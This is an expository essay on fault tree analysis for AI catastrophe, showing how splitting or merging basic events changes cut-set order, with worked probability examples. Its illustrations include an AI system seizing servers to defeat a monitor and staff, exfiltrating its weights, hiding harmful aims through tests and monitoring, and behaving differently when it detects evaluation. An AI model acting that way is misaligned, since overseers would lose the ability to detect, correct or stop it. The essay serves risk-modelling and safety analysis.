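# How the choice of basic events changes cut-set order in models of AI catastrophe

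## Fault trees, basic events and cut-set order

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a disaster could happen. The analyst names the disaster, asks which events would directly cause it, then asks the same about each of those events, stopping when further detail seems unnecessary. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the idea to Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories who worked on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large application, a study of reactor accidents. The method is now one of several candidates for modelling the risks of advanced AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, find no consensus on which candidate suits which risk.

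A finished fault tree shows how many failures have to coincide before the disaster happens. For a catastrophe caused by AI, that number can depend on how the modeller draws the tree. Suppose one modeller draws a box marked "alignment fails" and connects it directly to the catastrophe. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. In this tree, one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. A second modeller, looking at the same company and the same system, treats alignment as four safeguards: training, testing before release, monitoring in use, and the ability to shut the system down. This modeller draws a box for the failure of each safeguard, and the catastrophe requires all four failures, even though the two modellers may agree on all the facts.

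The second drawing is close to how many people in AI safety think. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a growing reliance on "defence in depth", which means using several redundant protections because no single technique guarantees safety. So when someone argues that an AI catastrophe is unlikely because many things would have to go wrong, or likely because one failure would cause it, the number of failures may reflect only how the modeller divided up the events.

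### The parts of a tree

The top event of a fault tree is the outcome that the tree explains. In models of AI risk, it is some form of AI catastrophe. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, that too general a top event makes the analysis unmanageable, while too specific a one gives too narrow a view of the system.

A gate joins the events below it. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. Vesely and colleagues stress that the inputs to an AND gate jointly cause the output, while the inputs to an OR gate are only more specific versions of it. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is a more specific version of "the valve is closed".

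Basic events are at the bottom of a fault tree, and the modeller does not divide them further. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) defines a basic event as one that is not the effect of other events in the model. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) describes basic events as elements that "need not be further refined". Neither definition requires a basic event to be simple, and it may have a long history of causes that the modeller has left out of the tree.

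Here is a small invented tree for an AI system inside a company. The top event, T, is that the system carries out a catastrophic action. T is the output of an AND gate with three inputs:

- H, a basic event: the system attempts the harmful action.
- G1, the automatic monitor does not block it. This is the output of an OR gate over M (the monitor misjudges the action as harmless) and C (the system has taken control of the company's servers).
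- G2, the staff do not stop the system in time. This is the output of an OR gate over S (the staff react too late) and, again, C.

The tree has four basic events: H, M, S and C. C is a shared event, which means it appears under more than one branch. It is shared because a system that controls the servers can both switch off the monitor and ignore the staff.

A cut set is any set of basic events that together bring about the top event. All four events form a cut set, but it includes events that aren't needed. A cut set is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer suffices. The order of a minimal cut set is the number of basic events in it, and the order of a model is that of its smallest minimal cut set.

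### Finding the cut sets from the top down

One could find the minimal cut sets of a tree this small by eye, but the general procedure is top-down substitution, which Jahanian sets out as a growing table. The procedure starts with T alone and replaces each gate's output with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go side by side in the same row, because all must occur. Each input of an OR gate gets its own row, because any one is enough. The procedure ends when only basic events remain.

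| Step | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| Start | T |
| Replace T (AND) | H, G1, G2 |
| Replace G1 (OR) | H, M, G2; and H, C, G2 |
| Replace G2 (OR) | H, M, S; H, M, C; H, C, S; and H, C, C |

Two tidying steps follow. The last row names C twice, and an event needs to occur only once, so the row becomes {H, C}. Then the analyst strikes out any row that contains the whole of a shorter one. Both {H, M, C} and {H, C, S} contain {H, C}, which means that M in the first and S in the second are to spare. Two minimal cut sets survive: {H, C}, of order 2, and {H, M, S}, of order 3. In Boolean algebra, with a dot for AND and a plus for OR, the whole derivation is

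T = H · (M + C) · (S + C) = H · C + H · M · S.

The model is of order 2, even though three branches meet at the top AND gate, because event C fails two of those branches at once. Counting branches would therefore overstate how many separate things must go wrong.

An engineer can also use the tree to find ways to prevent the top event. A path set is a set of basic events such that, if none of them occurs, the top event cannot occur. Vesely and colleagues find the minimal path sets by replacing every event with its non-occurrence, swapping AND and OR gates, and finding the minimal cut sets of the resulting tree. Here the minimal path sets are {H}, {M, C} and {S, C}. If the system never attempts the action, the top event cannot occur. If it might, the company has to keep control of its servers and have either a monitor that judges correctly or staff who react in time.

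Published fault trees also contain minimal cut sets of different orders. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, an underwater camera that lets the public alert a lock operator to waiting fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails (a minimal cut set of order 1) or if the public and the operator both fail to act (a minimal cut set of order 2).

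### Why engineers rank cut sets by order

Analysts usually list the smallest minimal cut sets first because they tend to be the most probable. If the basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, and each has probability p, then a minimal cut set of order k has probability p^k.

| Order | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
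| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16 |

When failures are rare, each extra event in a cut set greatly lowers the set's probability. Ranking cut sets by order requires very little data, only the belief that failures are rare and roughly equally likely, and this must be part of its appeal for AI, where data are thin. San Martín Silva and López Droguett (2024), in *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification*, call the number of components in each minimal cut set a powerful indication of a system's reliability. Some design rules concern only order. For example, a rule that no single component may bring down the system means that the tree may contain no minimal cut set of order 1.

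Ranking cut sets by order works well for the pressure tank that Vesely and colleagues use as a teaching example. A pump fills the tank, and the top event is the tank rupturing. The simplified tree has two minimal cut sets of order 1 and three of order 2. By their figures, failure of one relay accounts for 86% of the probability of a rupture, and failure of the tank itself accounts for 14%. The three cut sets of order 2 together contribute less than 0.1%.

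Order can determine which failures an analyst examines. Computing time rises steeply with the size of the cut sets, and Vesely and colleagues report that analysts often compute only those with one, two or perhaps three events, adding larger sets selectively where one common cause might trigger all the events in them. A failure that a modeller has divided into five events could therefore be left out of the analysis, even though it would be listed first if modelled as a single event.

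All of this assumes that the basic events are independent and that their probabilities are small and similar.

Basic events can have very different probabilities even in ordinary engineering. Jahanian analyzes a safety system made of sensors, a logic unit, a relay and valves, which has seven minimal cut sets, all of order 2. The pair of valves has a probability of about 4 in 100,000, while the pair made up of a sensor and the relay has a probability of about 4 in 10 billion, lower by a factor of about 100,000. A higher-order set can also be more likely than a lower-order one. Three independent events with a probability of 0.1 each form a set of order 3 that is ten times as likely as a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

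Cut-set order matters less when the basic events are likely, as the right-hand column of the table shows. At p = 0.5, going from order 1 to order 3 cuts the probability only by a factor of four, and at p = 0.9 it cuts it only from 0.9 to 0.73. Valve failures are rare because manufacturers have spent decades making them so, but the events in a fault tree about AI may not be as rare.

The ranking also compares cut sets one at a time, but a model can contain many of them. At p = 0.01, a hundred separate sets of order 2 together carry about the same risk as one set of order 1.

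### When one failure makes another more likely

Independence is probably the most doubtful of the three assumptions where AI is concerned. To do without it one needs conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the probability that B occurs once A has occurred, and the general rule for two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

For example, the chance that the first card drawn from a pack is an ace is 4/52. If it is, and the card isn't put back, the chance that the second is an ace is 3/51, so the chance of two aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the rule reduces to multiplying P(A) by P(B), as in p^k. In a longer series, each event's probability is conditional on all the earlier events. The same rule applies to the premise chain, an argument that reaches its conclusion through several premises, each with a probability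 conditional on those before it.

In each of the following three cases, the tree has order 4 and each of the four safeguards, considered alone, fails 1 time in 100. If the safeguards are independent, all four fail together 1 time in 100 million. But an AI system that learned during training to hide its aims may well also hide them in the tests, and from the monitors afterwards. If each safeguard after training fails half the time, given that all the earlier ones failed, the probability that all four fail is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 800. If the failure of training makes the other three certain to fail, the probability is 1 in 100, the same as for a single box with that probability.

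Dung and Mai likewise argue that using several alignment techniques would provide no additional protection if all of them had exactly the same failure modes. How far the failure modes overlap depends on the techniques, so they compare seven techniques against seven failure modes. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume independence, which modellers can rarely justify because capabilities tend to rise together. An AI system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection as well. Part of the difficulty is the amount of work involved in accounting for correlations, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated and a model with ten has forty-five.

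Engineers knew that fault trees could understate the probability of failure long before anyone applied them to AI. Vesely and colleagues caution that minimal cut sets of order 2 and above may be considerably more probable than calculated, because failures depend on each other. They criticize more strongly "absurd numbers" such as 10^-16, which eight independent events at p = 0.01 are enough to produce. They take so low a figure to mean that the system will fail much sooner in some way the analyst never considered.

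### Where the tree stops

The arithmetic so far takes the basic events as given, but the analyst has to choose them. Vesely and colleagues call the level at which division stops the limit of resolution. In their telephone example, an analyst could stop at the instrument or go on to its screws and transmitter, and in principle to molecules, atoms and nuclei. The standard symbols include a diamond for an event that the analyst could have developed further but did not, because it matters too little or because the information is missing. The analyst decides where to stop based on the purpose of the study and the available data, and the method has no rule that fixes the stopping point. AI risk modelling has no settled custom either. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that models should break harm down into causal steps, but disagreed about how finely.

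Andrews and Lunt remark that different engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system failure, yet trees that express the same logic have the same minimal cut sets. An analyst can therefore change the order by changing the list of basic events, but not by rearranging the gates over a fixed list without altering the logic. Splitting replaces one basic event with a gate that has several events under it. This turned the one-box picture of alignment into the four-box picture, and merging those four events into one broader event turns it back.

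## How splitting and merging events changes the order

How splitting an event changes the order depends on which gate replaces it and whether any of the new events also appear elsewhere in the tree. Two rules about the size of cut sets cover every case. Let m(E) be the number of basic events in the smallest cut set of E, where E may be a basic event, the output of a gate or the top event. If E is a basic event, m(E) is 1, and if E is the top event, m(E) is the order of the model.

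### The rules for OR and AND gates

Whatever is enough to bring about one input of an OR gate is enough for the output. The smallest cut set of the output is therefore the smallest one under any of its inputs:

m(E1 or E2) = min(m(E1), m(E2)).

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives an example from computer security. An attack tree is a fault tree whose basic events are an attacker's steps instead of failures. In the example, a thief can learn a PIN code by stealing a notebook, which is one step, or by intercepting transactions and breaking their weak encryption, which is two. The shorter way takes one step, so the tree is of order 1.

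Under an AND gate, a cut set has to bring about every input. It can't be smaller than the smallest cut set of any one input, and putting together the smallest cut sets of all the inputs always gives a set that works. So m lies between the largest input value and the sum:

max(m(E1), m(E2)) ≤ m(E1 and E2) ≤ m(E1) + m(E2).

If the inputs share no events, the combined set contains no repeats, and m equals the sum of the inputs' values of m. In the previous section's company tree, the top AND gate has three inputs, each with m = 1, so the order must be 1, 2 or 3. The order is 2 because two of the inputs share an event, the system's control of the servers.

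Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, show how adding can overcount. An intruder has to get past a turnstile and through a secured door. Distracting the guard deals with the turnstile for $30, and following an employee in deals with the door for $80. A forged badge costs $100 and works for both. Adding the cheapest way past each barrier gives $110, but the cheapest attack is the $100 badge. Counting steps instead of dollars produces the same error, since adding gives an order of 2 but the badge alone is a cut set of order 1. Getting the right answer from the two branches requires knowing the cheapest way past both barriers together as well as the cheapest way past each.

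The $110 figure would be correct if the intruder had to forge a new badge for each barrier. A modeller who draws two badge events instead of one raises the cut set's order from 1 to 2.

Calculating gate by gate stays correct for some other measures, even with shared events. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this holds when combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. One such measure is the skill needed for the hardest step of an attack, since using a forged badge twice doesn't make it harder to forge. Order, by contrast, is calculated by adding, so the analyst has to trace each shared event through the whole tree to avoid counting it twice. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) proves that finding the smallest minimal set in a tree with shared events is NP-hard. No known method does it for every such tree in polynomial time.

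### Splitting one event

Suppose a modeller replaces one basic event with an AND gate over j new events that appear nowhere else in the model. Every minimal cut set that contained the old event now contains the j new events instead, so its order rises by j − 1. The other minimal cut sets don't change.

The company tree has two minimal cut sets, {H, C} and {H, M, S}, where H is the attempted action, C is the system's control of the servers, M is the monitor's mistake and S is the staff's slow reaction. If the modeller splits C into three steps, in which the system obtains a password (C1), uses it to get administrator rights (C2) and changes the access settings (C3), then {H, C} becomes {H, C1, C2, C3}, which has order 4. The model's order rises only from 2 to 3, because {H, M, S} does not contain C and is now the smallest cut set.

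The split has also reversed the ranking. Taking over the servers ranked first and now ranks below the failure of the monitor and the staff. An analyst who computes cut sets only up to order 3 would miss the server takeover. Splitting H would have raised the order of both cut sets equally and left the ranking unchanged.

A takeover of the servers is just as likely after the split. If P(C) was 0.01, the probability that all three steps occur must also be 0.01. If the steps are independent and equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.22. Giving each step the old figure of 0.01 instead would cut the calculated probability of a takeover to one in a million, with no new evidence about the servers to justify the change.

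Splitting an event by OR into j new events turns each minimal cut set that contained it into j sets of the same size. Remenyte and Andrews write in *Qualitative analysis of complex modularized fault trees using binary decision diagrams* that AND gates increase the number of events in each minimal cut set, while OR gates increase the number of minimal cut sets. Suppose the modeller splits C by OR into "control through a stolen password" and "control through a software flaw". Then {H, C} becomes two cut sets, {H, C1} and {H, C2}, both of order 2, and the model is still of order 2.

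If a modeller splits each event in a three-event cut set into four alternatives, that one cut set becomes 64. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets.

In Vesely and colleagues' detailed fault tree for a pressure tank, "secondary" failures, which are caused by conditions outside a component's design limits, are listed separately from the component's ordinary failures. This tree has 5 minimal cut sets of order 1 and 24 of order 2. Vesely and colleagues then merge the two kinds of failure by redefining the ordinary failures to include failure from any cause and deleting the secondary ones, which leaves 3 minimal cut sets of order 1 and 10 of order 2. The lowest order is 1 in both trees, but the total number of minimal cut sets falls from 29 to 13. The number of cut sets is therefore no safer a guide than their order if one doesn't know how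 finely the modeller divided the events.

### Splitting two events that share a cause

Cut-set order can fall if the modeller splits two events and finds the same cause under both.

Suppose a harmful action goes ahead only if two reviewers both approve it by mistake. Call the mistakes A and B, and give each a probability of 0.1. The tree is T = A · B, and its only minimal cut set, {A, B}, has order 2. If the mistakes are independent, P(T) is 0.01.

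Now the modeller asks why the reviewers make mistakes. It turns out that both rely on the same activity log. Let C now stand for the event that the log is false, in which case both reviewers approve the action, and let P(C) be 0.05. Let A2 and B2 be mistakes that the reviewers make for separate reasons. Then

A = C + A2 and B = C + B2.

Take C, A2 and B2 to be independent. Each reviewer must still make a mistake 1 time in 10, so 1 − 0.95 × (1 − P(A2)) = 0.1, which makes P(A2) about 0.053. P(B2) is the same. Substituting into the tree gives

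T = (C + A2) · (C + B2) = C + A2 · B2.

There are now two minimal cut sets, {C} and {A2, B2}, and the order has fallen from 2 to 1. The probability of the top event is

P(T) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.053,

more than five times the 0.01 that independence gave. (That P(T) comes out the same as P(A2) is an accident of these numbers.) The false log alone accounts for 95% of it.

The coarse tree gives the same answer once the modeller enters the dependence between A and B. When the first reviewer makes a mistake, the log is false half the time, since 0.05 is half of 0.1, and the second reviewer is then certain to make one too. In the other half of cases, the second reviewer makes a mistake with a probability of only 0.053. So P(B given A) is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.053, or about 0.526, and

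P(T) = 0.1 × 0.526 ≈ 0.053.

The two trees give the same probability for the harmful action, but the coarse tree has order 2 and the fine tree has order 1. The coarse tree is still correct, because it includes the effect of the shared log as a conditional probability, whereas the fine tree includes the log as an event. It would be a mistake to assume that A and B are independent when using the coarse tree.

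Adding detail therefore doesn't always make a catastrophe appear to need more failures. A shared event also limits the increase when the modeller splits events by AND. If A is C · A2 and B is C · B2, then T is C · A2 · B2, which has order 3 rather than the order 4 it would have if A and B shared no event.

Nuclear engineers routinely look for shared causes. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach for backup components of the same kind, which replaces the basic event for each component's failure with an OR gate. In its example of three pumps, the gate for the first pump has four inputs: the pump fails alone, it fails with the second pump, it fails with the third, or all three fail together. The probabilities come from numerical models such as the alpha factor model and the Basic Parametric Model.

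Suppose an accident happens only if all three pumps fail. Before the replacement, there is one minimal cut set, of order 3. Afterwards there are eight: one of order 1 (the joint failure of all three), six of order 2 and one of order 3. Bäckström and colleagues warn that giving backups full credit can hide real risks, while giving them none makes it impossible to tell which safety investments are worth making.

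### When merging does no harm

Merging reverses these steps, and whether it loses information depends on whether the merged events form a module. A module affects the top event only through its own output and shares no events with the rest of the tree. Vesely and colleagues describe it as a group of components that behaves like one large component, so an analyst who knows the state of the whole learns nothing more about the top event from the states of the parts.

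Remenyte and Andrews work through a tree with six minimal cut sets: {a}, {b}, {c, d, e}, {c, d, f}, {c, d, g} and {c, d, h}. To save computing time, they merge events that always occur together under the same type of gate, such as c and d, and then treat larger modules as single events. The same combination of failures therefore has three different orders in the course of one analysis:

| What the analyst has merged | The cut set containing c, d and f | Order |
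|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {c, d, f} | 3 |
| c with d | {c-and-d, f} | 2 |
| The whole branch that contains c, d and f | {branch} | 1 |

Merging these modules does no harm because the analyst can reverse it. Remenyte and Andrews substitute the original events back in at the end and recover all six cut sets. To keep only cut sets of order 2 or less, they count c and d as two events and delete the four longer sets. If they had counted the merged event as one, all four would have stayed.

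Remenyte and Andrews use a simple test for modules. A computer program goes through the tree branch by branch, numbering its steps. If it finds an event below some gate before it first reaches that gate, or again after it finishes with that gate, the event must also be under another gate, so the gate being tested is not the top of a module. In their example, one gate fails the test because f and g appear both below it and elsewhere.

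The company tree shows what goes wrong when a modeller merges events that are not a module. Suppose H, M, S and C are independent and each has a probability of 0.01. The modeller merges everything under "the monitor does not block it" into one basic event and everything under "the staff do not stop it" into another, although both branches contain C, the system's control of the servers. The new tree has a single minimal cut set, of order 3, and no longer contains {H, C}, the most important cut set in the original. Each merged event has a probability of about 0.02, and multiplying as if they were independent gives P(T) as about 1 in 250,000, when the correct figure is about 1 in 10,000.

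The modeller could correct the probability by replacing 0.02, the chance that the staff fail, with about 0.51, the chance that they fail given that the monitor has failed. The tree would still have no box for control of the servers, so readers could not learn from it that protecting the servers would protect both safeguards. It would be better to merge the two branches into one event, "the safeguards fail". This larger group contains every occurrence of C, so it is a module, and its probability of about 0.01 gives the correct result without further adjustment.

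A module can still be statistically dependent on the rest of the tree. Nicoletti and colleagues define two parts of a tree as independent if no basic event influences both, which depends on how the modeller has drawn the tree. In the coarse tree of the two reviewers, A and B share no basic event, so they meet this condition, yet one reviewer's mistake raises the probability of the other's from 0.1 to 0.526. A modeller who merges a module still has to check whether something outside the tree connects it to the other events.

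### The order has a floor but no ceiling

A modeller can make the order of a cut set as high as they like by splitting an event, because an AND gate can have any number of inputs. For example, an AI system might copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a server outside the company. The modeller can represent this as an AND gate with two inputs, one for copying each half of the file. They could also divide the file into ten or a hundred parts, which would give the gate ten or a hundred inputs.

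Suppose the probability that the system copies the whole file is 0.01. The table gives the probability each part must have if the parts are independent and equally likely, and the result if the modeller mistakenly gives each part a probability of 0.01.

| Number of parts | Correct probability for each part | Result if each part keeps 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
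| 4 | 0.32 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 1 in 10^200 |

The parts of a file transfer are not independent, because a transfer that has started will usually finish. The first part would have a probability a little above 0.01, and the others would be close to certain once it had gone through, but the order would still be 10 or 100.

Splitting one event into two raises the order only if neither new event implies the other. "The system has copied half the file" and "the system has copied the whole file" don't meet this condition, because the second implies the first. The second is therefore enough by itself, and the true order is 1. An ordinary cut-set calculation treats each basic event as a separate variable, so it would give the order as 2 unless the modeller noticed the overlap.

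Any tree becomes a tree of order 1 if the modeller merges everything into a single event called "an AI catastrophe happens". This is the lowest possible order, because an order of 0 would mean that the catastrophe occurs even if none of the basic events does. By splitting and merging events, the modeller can make the order any whole number from 1 up, so the claim that a catastrophe is of order six means very little without the list of events.

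### What stays the same

The probability of the top event does not depend on how the modeller divides it up, provided that the joint probabilities are right. The catastrophe covers the same possible futures whether one box or ten describe it. When a modeller splits an event E by AND, the rule for conditional probability guarantees the match:

P(E) = P(E1) × P(E2 given E1) × P(E3 given E1 and E2) × …

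The condition about joint probabilities becomes harder to meet as the tree grows. For n events under one AND gate, n probabilities are enough, each conditional on the earlier events. In a tree that mixes gates, the modeller may need the probability of every combination of events. That takes 3 numbers for two events, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. Assuming independence reduces the ten-event case to ten numbers, which is presumably why modellers so often do it. But the assumption can also make a finer tree's probability less accurate than a coarse one's.

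A sufficient event also remains sufficient when it is split. If a false log is enough to get a harmful action approved, it's still enough after a modeller divides it into "someone alters the log" and "nobody notices", although the cut set now has two members that must both occur. The false log was also enough to defeat both reviewers when the coarse tree had no box for it. That tree was of order 2 because neither reviewer's mistake was enough by itself. It didn't show that no single event could defeat both reviewers, since it covered only the events that the modeller had listed.

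### Cut sets and path sets

A path set is a set of events whose non-occurrence rules out the top event. Splitting an event has the opposite effect on path sets to its effect on cut sets. If the modeller splits an event by AND into j new events, each minimal path set that contained the original event becomes j path sets of the same size. If the modeller splits it by OR, each minimal path set that contained it gains j − 1 members.

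Vesely and colleagues give the example of a reactor that receives water through one valve and then through either of two pumps. The water stops if the valve closes or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The minimal path sets are {valve, pump 1} and {valve, pump 2}, because the water keeps flowing if the valve stays open and at least one pump works. If we split the valve's failure by AND into "the valve closes" and "the operator does not reopen it", the order rises from 1 to 2. The number of minimal path sets rises from two to four, because the valve staying open and the operator reopening it can each be paired with either pump.

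In the simplest case, n events meet at a single AND gate, which gives one minimal cut set of order n and n minimal path sets of size one. "Ten things must all go wrong" and "preventing any one of ten things is enough" therefore describe the same tree. However, each of the ten preventive measures may be weak. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.01 and the ten events are independent and equally likely, each measure works only 37% of the time. If the modeller merges the ten events into one, the single remaining measure works 99% of the time, but the catastrophe is as likely as before.

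A single OR gate over n events has n minimal cut sets of order 1 and only one minimal path set, which contains all n events, so safety requires avoiding every one of them. Splitting "alignment fails" by OR into ten possible flaws therefore produces a tree in which developers have to avoid all ten, whereas splitting it by AND into ten safeguards that must all fail produces a tree in which a single working safeguard prevents the failure. Both trees can accurately describe the same company if each flaw would defeat every safeguard.

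## What can justify one choice of basic events over another

When two such different trees both describe a company accurately, accuracy can't settle which of them to count failures in. A modeller who wants the order to mean something needs a further reason for stopping at one level of detail. Five reasons seem plausible:

- Failure data exist at that level.
- The events are close to independent.
- Someone can change how one part works without changing how the others work.
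- People make decisions at that level.
- Dividing the events further would reveal no shared cause.

The failure of a pump in a nuclear power station meets these conditions fairly well, but "alignment fails" meets few of them. Dividing it into failures of individual safeguards helps less than one might expect.

### What the engineering handbooks advise

Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want to calculate a probability to set the limit of resolution at component failures for which they can get data. They prefer that the analyst set the limit before starting, but accept that it may have to move, for instance when a system's drawings turn out to be less detailed than expected. The analyst assumes no knowledge of interactions below the limit, so every basic event involves an assumption about what lies beneath it.

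NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) is more specific. It tells analysts to break events down to the level with the best failure data, and to go further if someone has to make a decision about a subcomponent or if they can't show that an event is independent of the others, perhaps because two systems share a power supply. If the tree is part of a larger study of accident sequences, they should stop where data exist or where the tree captures the dependencies between systems, whichever is more detailed. An analyst may therefore have to go below the level of the data to capture a known dependency.

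Neither handbook treats "component" as a fixed category. In Vesely and colleagues' example of a fuel line, "valve unable to open" is a way for the valve to fail, a cause of failure in the fuel subsystem, and an effect of failure in the actuator that moves the valve. The same event may be the top event in a component designer's fault tree and a basic event in a systems analyst's.

They do have a rule for recognizing a component fault, however, and it bears directly on order. For each event, the analyst asks whether it can consist of a component failure. If it can, the analyst puts an OR gate under it and looks for three kinds of fault:

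- A primary fault occurs in conditions that the component was built for, as when a tank ruptures below its rated pressure because of a bad weld.
- A secondary fault occurs outside those conditions, as when the pressure exceeds the rating.
- A command fault is proper operation at the wrong time or place, as when a drawbridge opens because the attendant gave the order too early.

If the event can't consist of a component failure, it is a fault in the state of the system. The analyst then looks for its immediate causes and may need an AND gate to combine them.

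Once an analyst has reached the components, the next step down is therefore a split by OR, which adds cut sets without making any of them larger. This is probably much of the reason order is useful in engineering. When "Alignment fails" stands for the failure of four safeguards, it is a fault in the state of a system by this rule, so an analyst who followed the handbook would break it down further.

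### Where a pump begins and ends

*Component Performance Study* (Houghton and Hamzebee, 2000) treats a pump, its motor and its circuit breaker as one assembly. Suppose the water stops only if two such assemblies both fail. If the modeller divides each assembly into its three parts, any of which can stop it, the single cut set becomes nine, each still of order 2. The order stays the same as long as the modeller divides only by parts, but dividing by causes could raise it. For example, a motor might burn out only if its insulation is weak and the current surges.

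The pump's boundary is partly a convention. Idaho National Laboratory's *System and Component Descriptions, Boundaries, and Failure Modes* gives the rules for recording shared failures in US nuclear plants. Room cooling is outside every component's boundary, since equipment can usually run for a while without it. A breaker that trips because of a fault elsewhere has worked correctly and doesn't count as failed. A test result generally counts as a failure only if it is more than 10% outside the acceptable range, though a different committee might have chosen 5%.

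But because the rules are written down, a modeller can make sure that "pump fails" means the same in the fault tree as in the records. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) estimates how often components such as pumps fail to start or fail to run, mostly from plant data for 2006 to 2020. The US regulator uses the results in its risk models.

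Engineers also redraw component boundaries when one cause can affect components of different types. A plant may have one pump driven by a motor and another by a turbine, so that a fault in one kind of drive doesn't disable both. The two pumps can still share a fault in the part that moves the water. Idaho National Laboratory therefore made that part a separate component, the "pump volute", so that analysts could record failures shared by pumps of different types.

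The remaining conditions hold too. A crew can replace a motor without changing how the valves work, and plant managers buy, test and repair pumps as units.

### Testing "alignment fails"

**Failure data.** An engineer can calculate how often a pump fails to start by dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts. Alignment has no obvious equivalent, because failures could be counted per training run, per release or per conversation. It also isn't clear what to count as a failure, since a system that ignores a formatting request and a system that sabotages its developers both depart from what the developers intended. Jackson and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical analogues, and that incident records often lack detail about the tools and capabilities involved.

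Dividing the box makes some measurement possible. For example, developers can plant harmful actions and count how many a monitor misses. However, experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned about "evaluation awareness", in which an AI system recognizes that it is being tested. If a system behaves differently when it believes the situation is real, the miss rate from planted cases may be far too low.

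The handbook's three kinds of fault are hard to tell apart for AI systems as well. A tank's rated pressure separates its primary faults from its secondary ones, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended environments and has no comparable rating. Command faults are also hard to identify, because a system that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions is an alignment failure if judged by the developers' intentions, but perhaps not if judged by the user's. Two modellers could therefore use the same box in a fault tree to mean different events.

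**Independence.** The four safeguards can fail together if the system hides its aims. A modeller can deal with this by merging all four failures, which gives order 1, or by following NASA's advice and dividing them until the shared part has its own box. Let A be the event that training leaves the system with harmful aims, and D the event that the system hides them, so that it passes the tests, satisfies the monitor and gives nobody a reason to shut it down. Let X, Y and Z be failures of those three safeguards for separate reasons. Then alignment fails if

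A · (D + X) · (D + Y) · (D + Z) = A · D + A · X · Y · Z,

which has order 2. If D is likelier once A has happened, even this tree needs a conditional probability. Independence therefore doesn't determine a single order, but it does count against the tree with four unrelated boxes, whose order of 4 makes the company look best protected.

**Separate changes.** This condition concerns how the parts work. Stopping a pump cuts off the water to a valve, but the valve still opens and closes as before. Retraining an AI system, however, changes the one set of weights that governs how it behaves in tests, under monitoring and when told to stop. Developers who train the system on the monitor's verdicts may teach it to satisfy the monitor without changing its aims.

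A company can install a better monitor or restrict the system's access to servers without changing its weights, so separating the system from the controls around it is easier to defend than the fourfold division. Vesely and colleagues advise against splitting any control system into pieces, because problems often occur where subsystems meet. Their advice seems to apply to alignment, which looks more like a control system than a pump.

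The decisions a model is meant to inform can justify its choice of basic events. A company decides separately how to train a system, when to release it and how closely to monitor it, so it has a use for several basic events. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release may want only one probability. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that a model for judging whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may need a different structure from one for choosing between safeguards. The company and the regulator can each justify their own tree, but neither can treat the resulting cut-set order as a property of the AI system.

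One justification for a choice of basic events is that they have no shared cause beneath them. A finished tree can't establish this, because any such cause would be below the level where the tree stops, as the false log was beneath the two reviewers' mistakes. For pumps, analysts can check indirectly by using records of joint failures, without modelling the parts of every pump. Nobody has comparable records for alignment, but a modeller can at least divide each basic event once more and look for shared causes, such as one team that wrote both the tests and the monitor, or one AI model that serves as both the monitor and the system being monitored. If another round finds none, it is reasonable to stop, though a later round might still find one.

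### When more detail needs data that nobody has

For AI, dependence between safeguards is a reason to divide them further, though the shortage of data is a reason to stop early. NASA's rule favours the finer tree, but NASA can usually expect to find some data for components such as valves and pumps.

The experts at the AI workshop disagreed about resolution but were sceptical that the available data justify more complexity. They worried that a detailed model could look more accurate than it is while its results depended heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. Adding parameters also increases the number of pairs that might be correlated. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n parameters, so going from ten parameters to twenty raises the number from 45 to 190. Modelling the dependencies explicitly can require new parameters, which Jackson and colleagues warn may be so uncertain that they defeat the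 purpose.

This is a good argument for coarse models, but it concerns what modellers can estimate. If a modeller stops at one basic event for lack of data, the resulting order of 1 is not evidence that a single failure would be enough. Nor can a modeller show that the world is robust by dividing that event without data until the order reaches 10.

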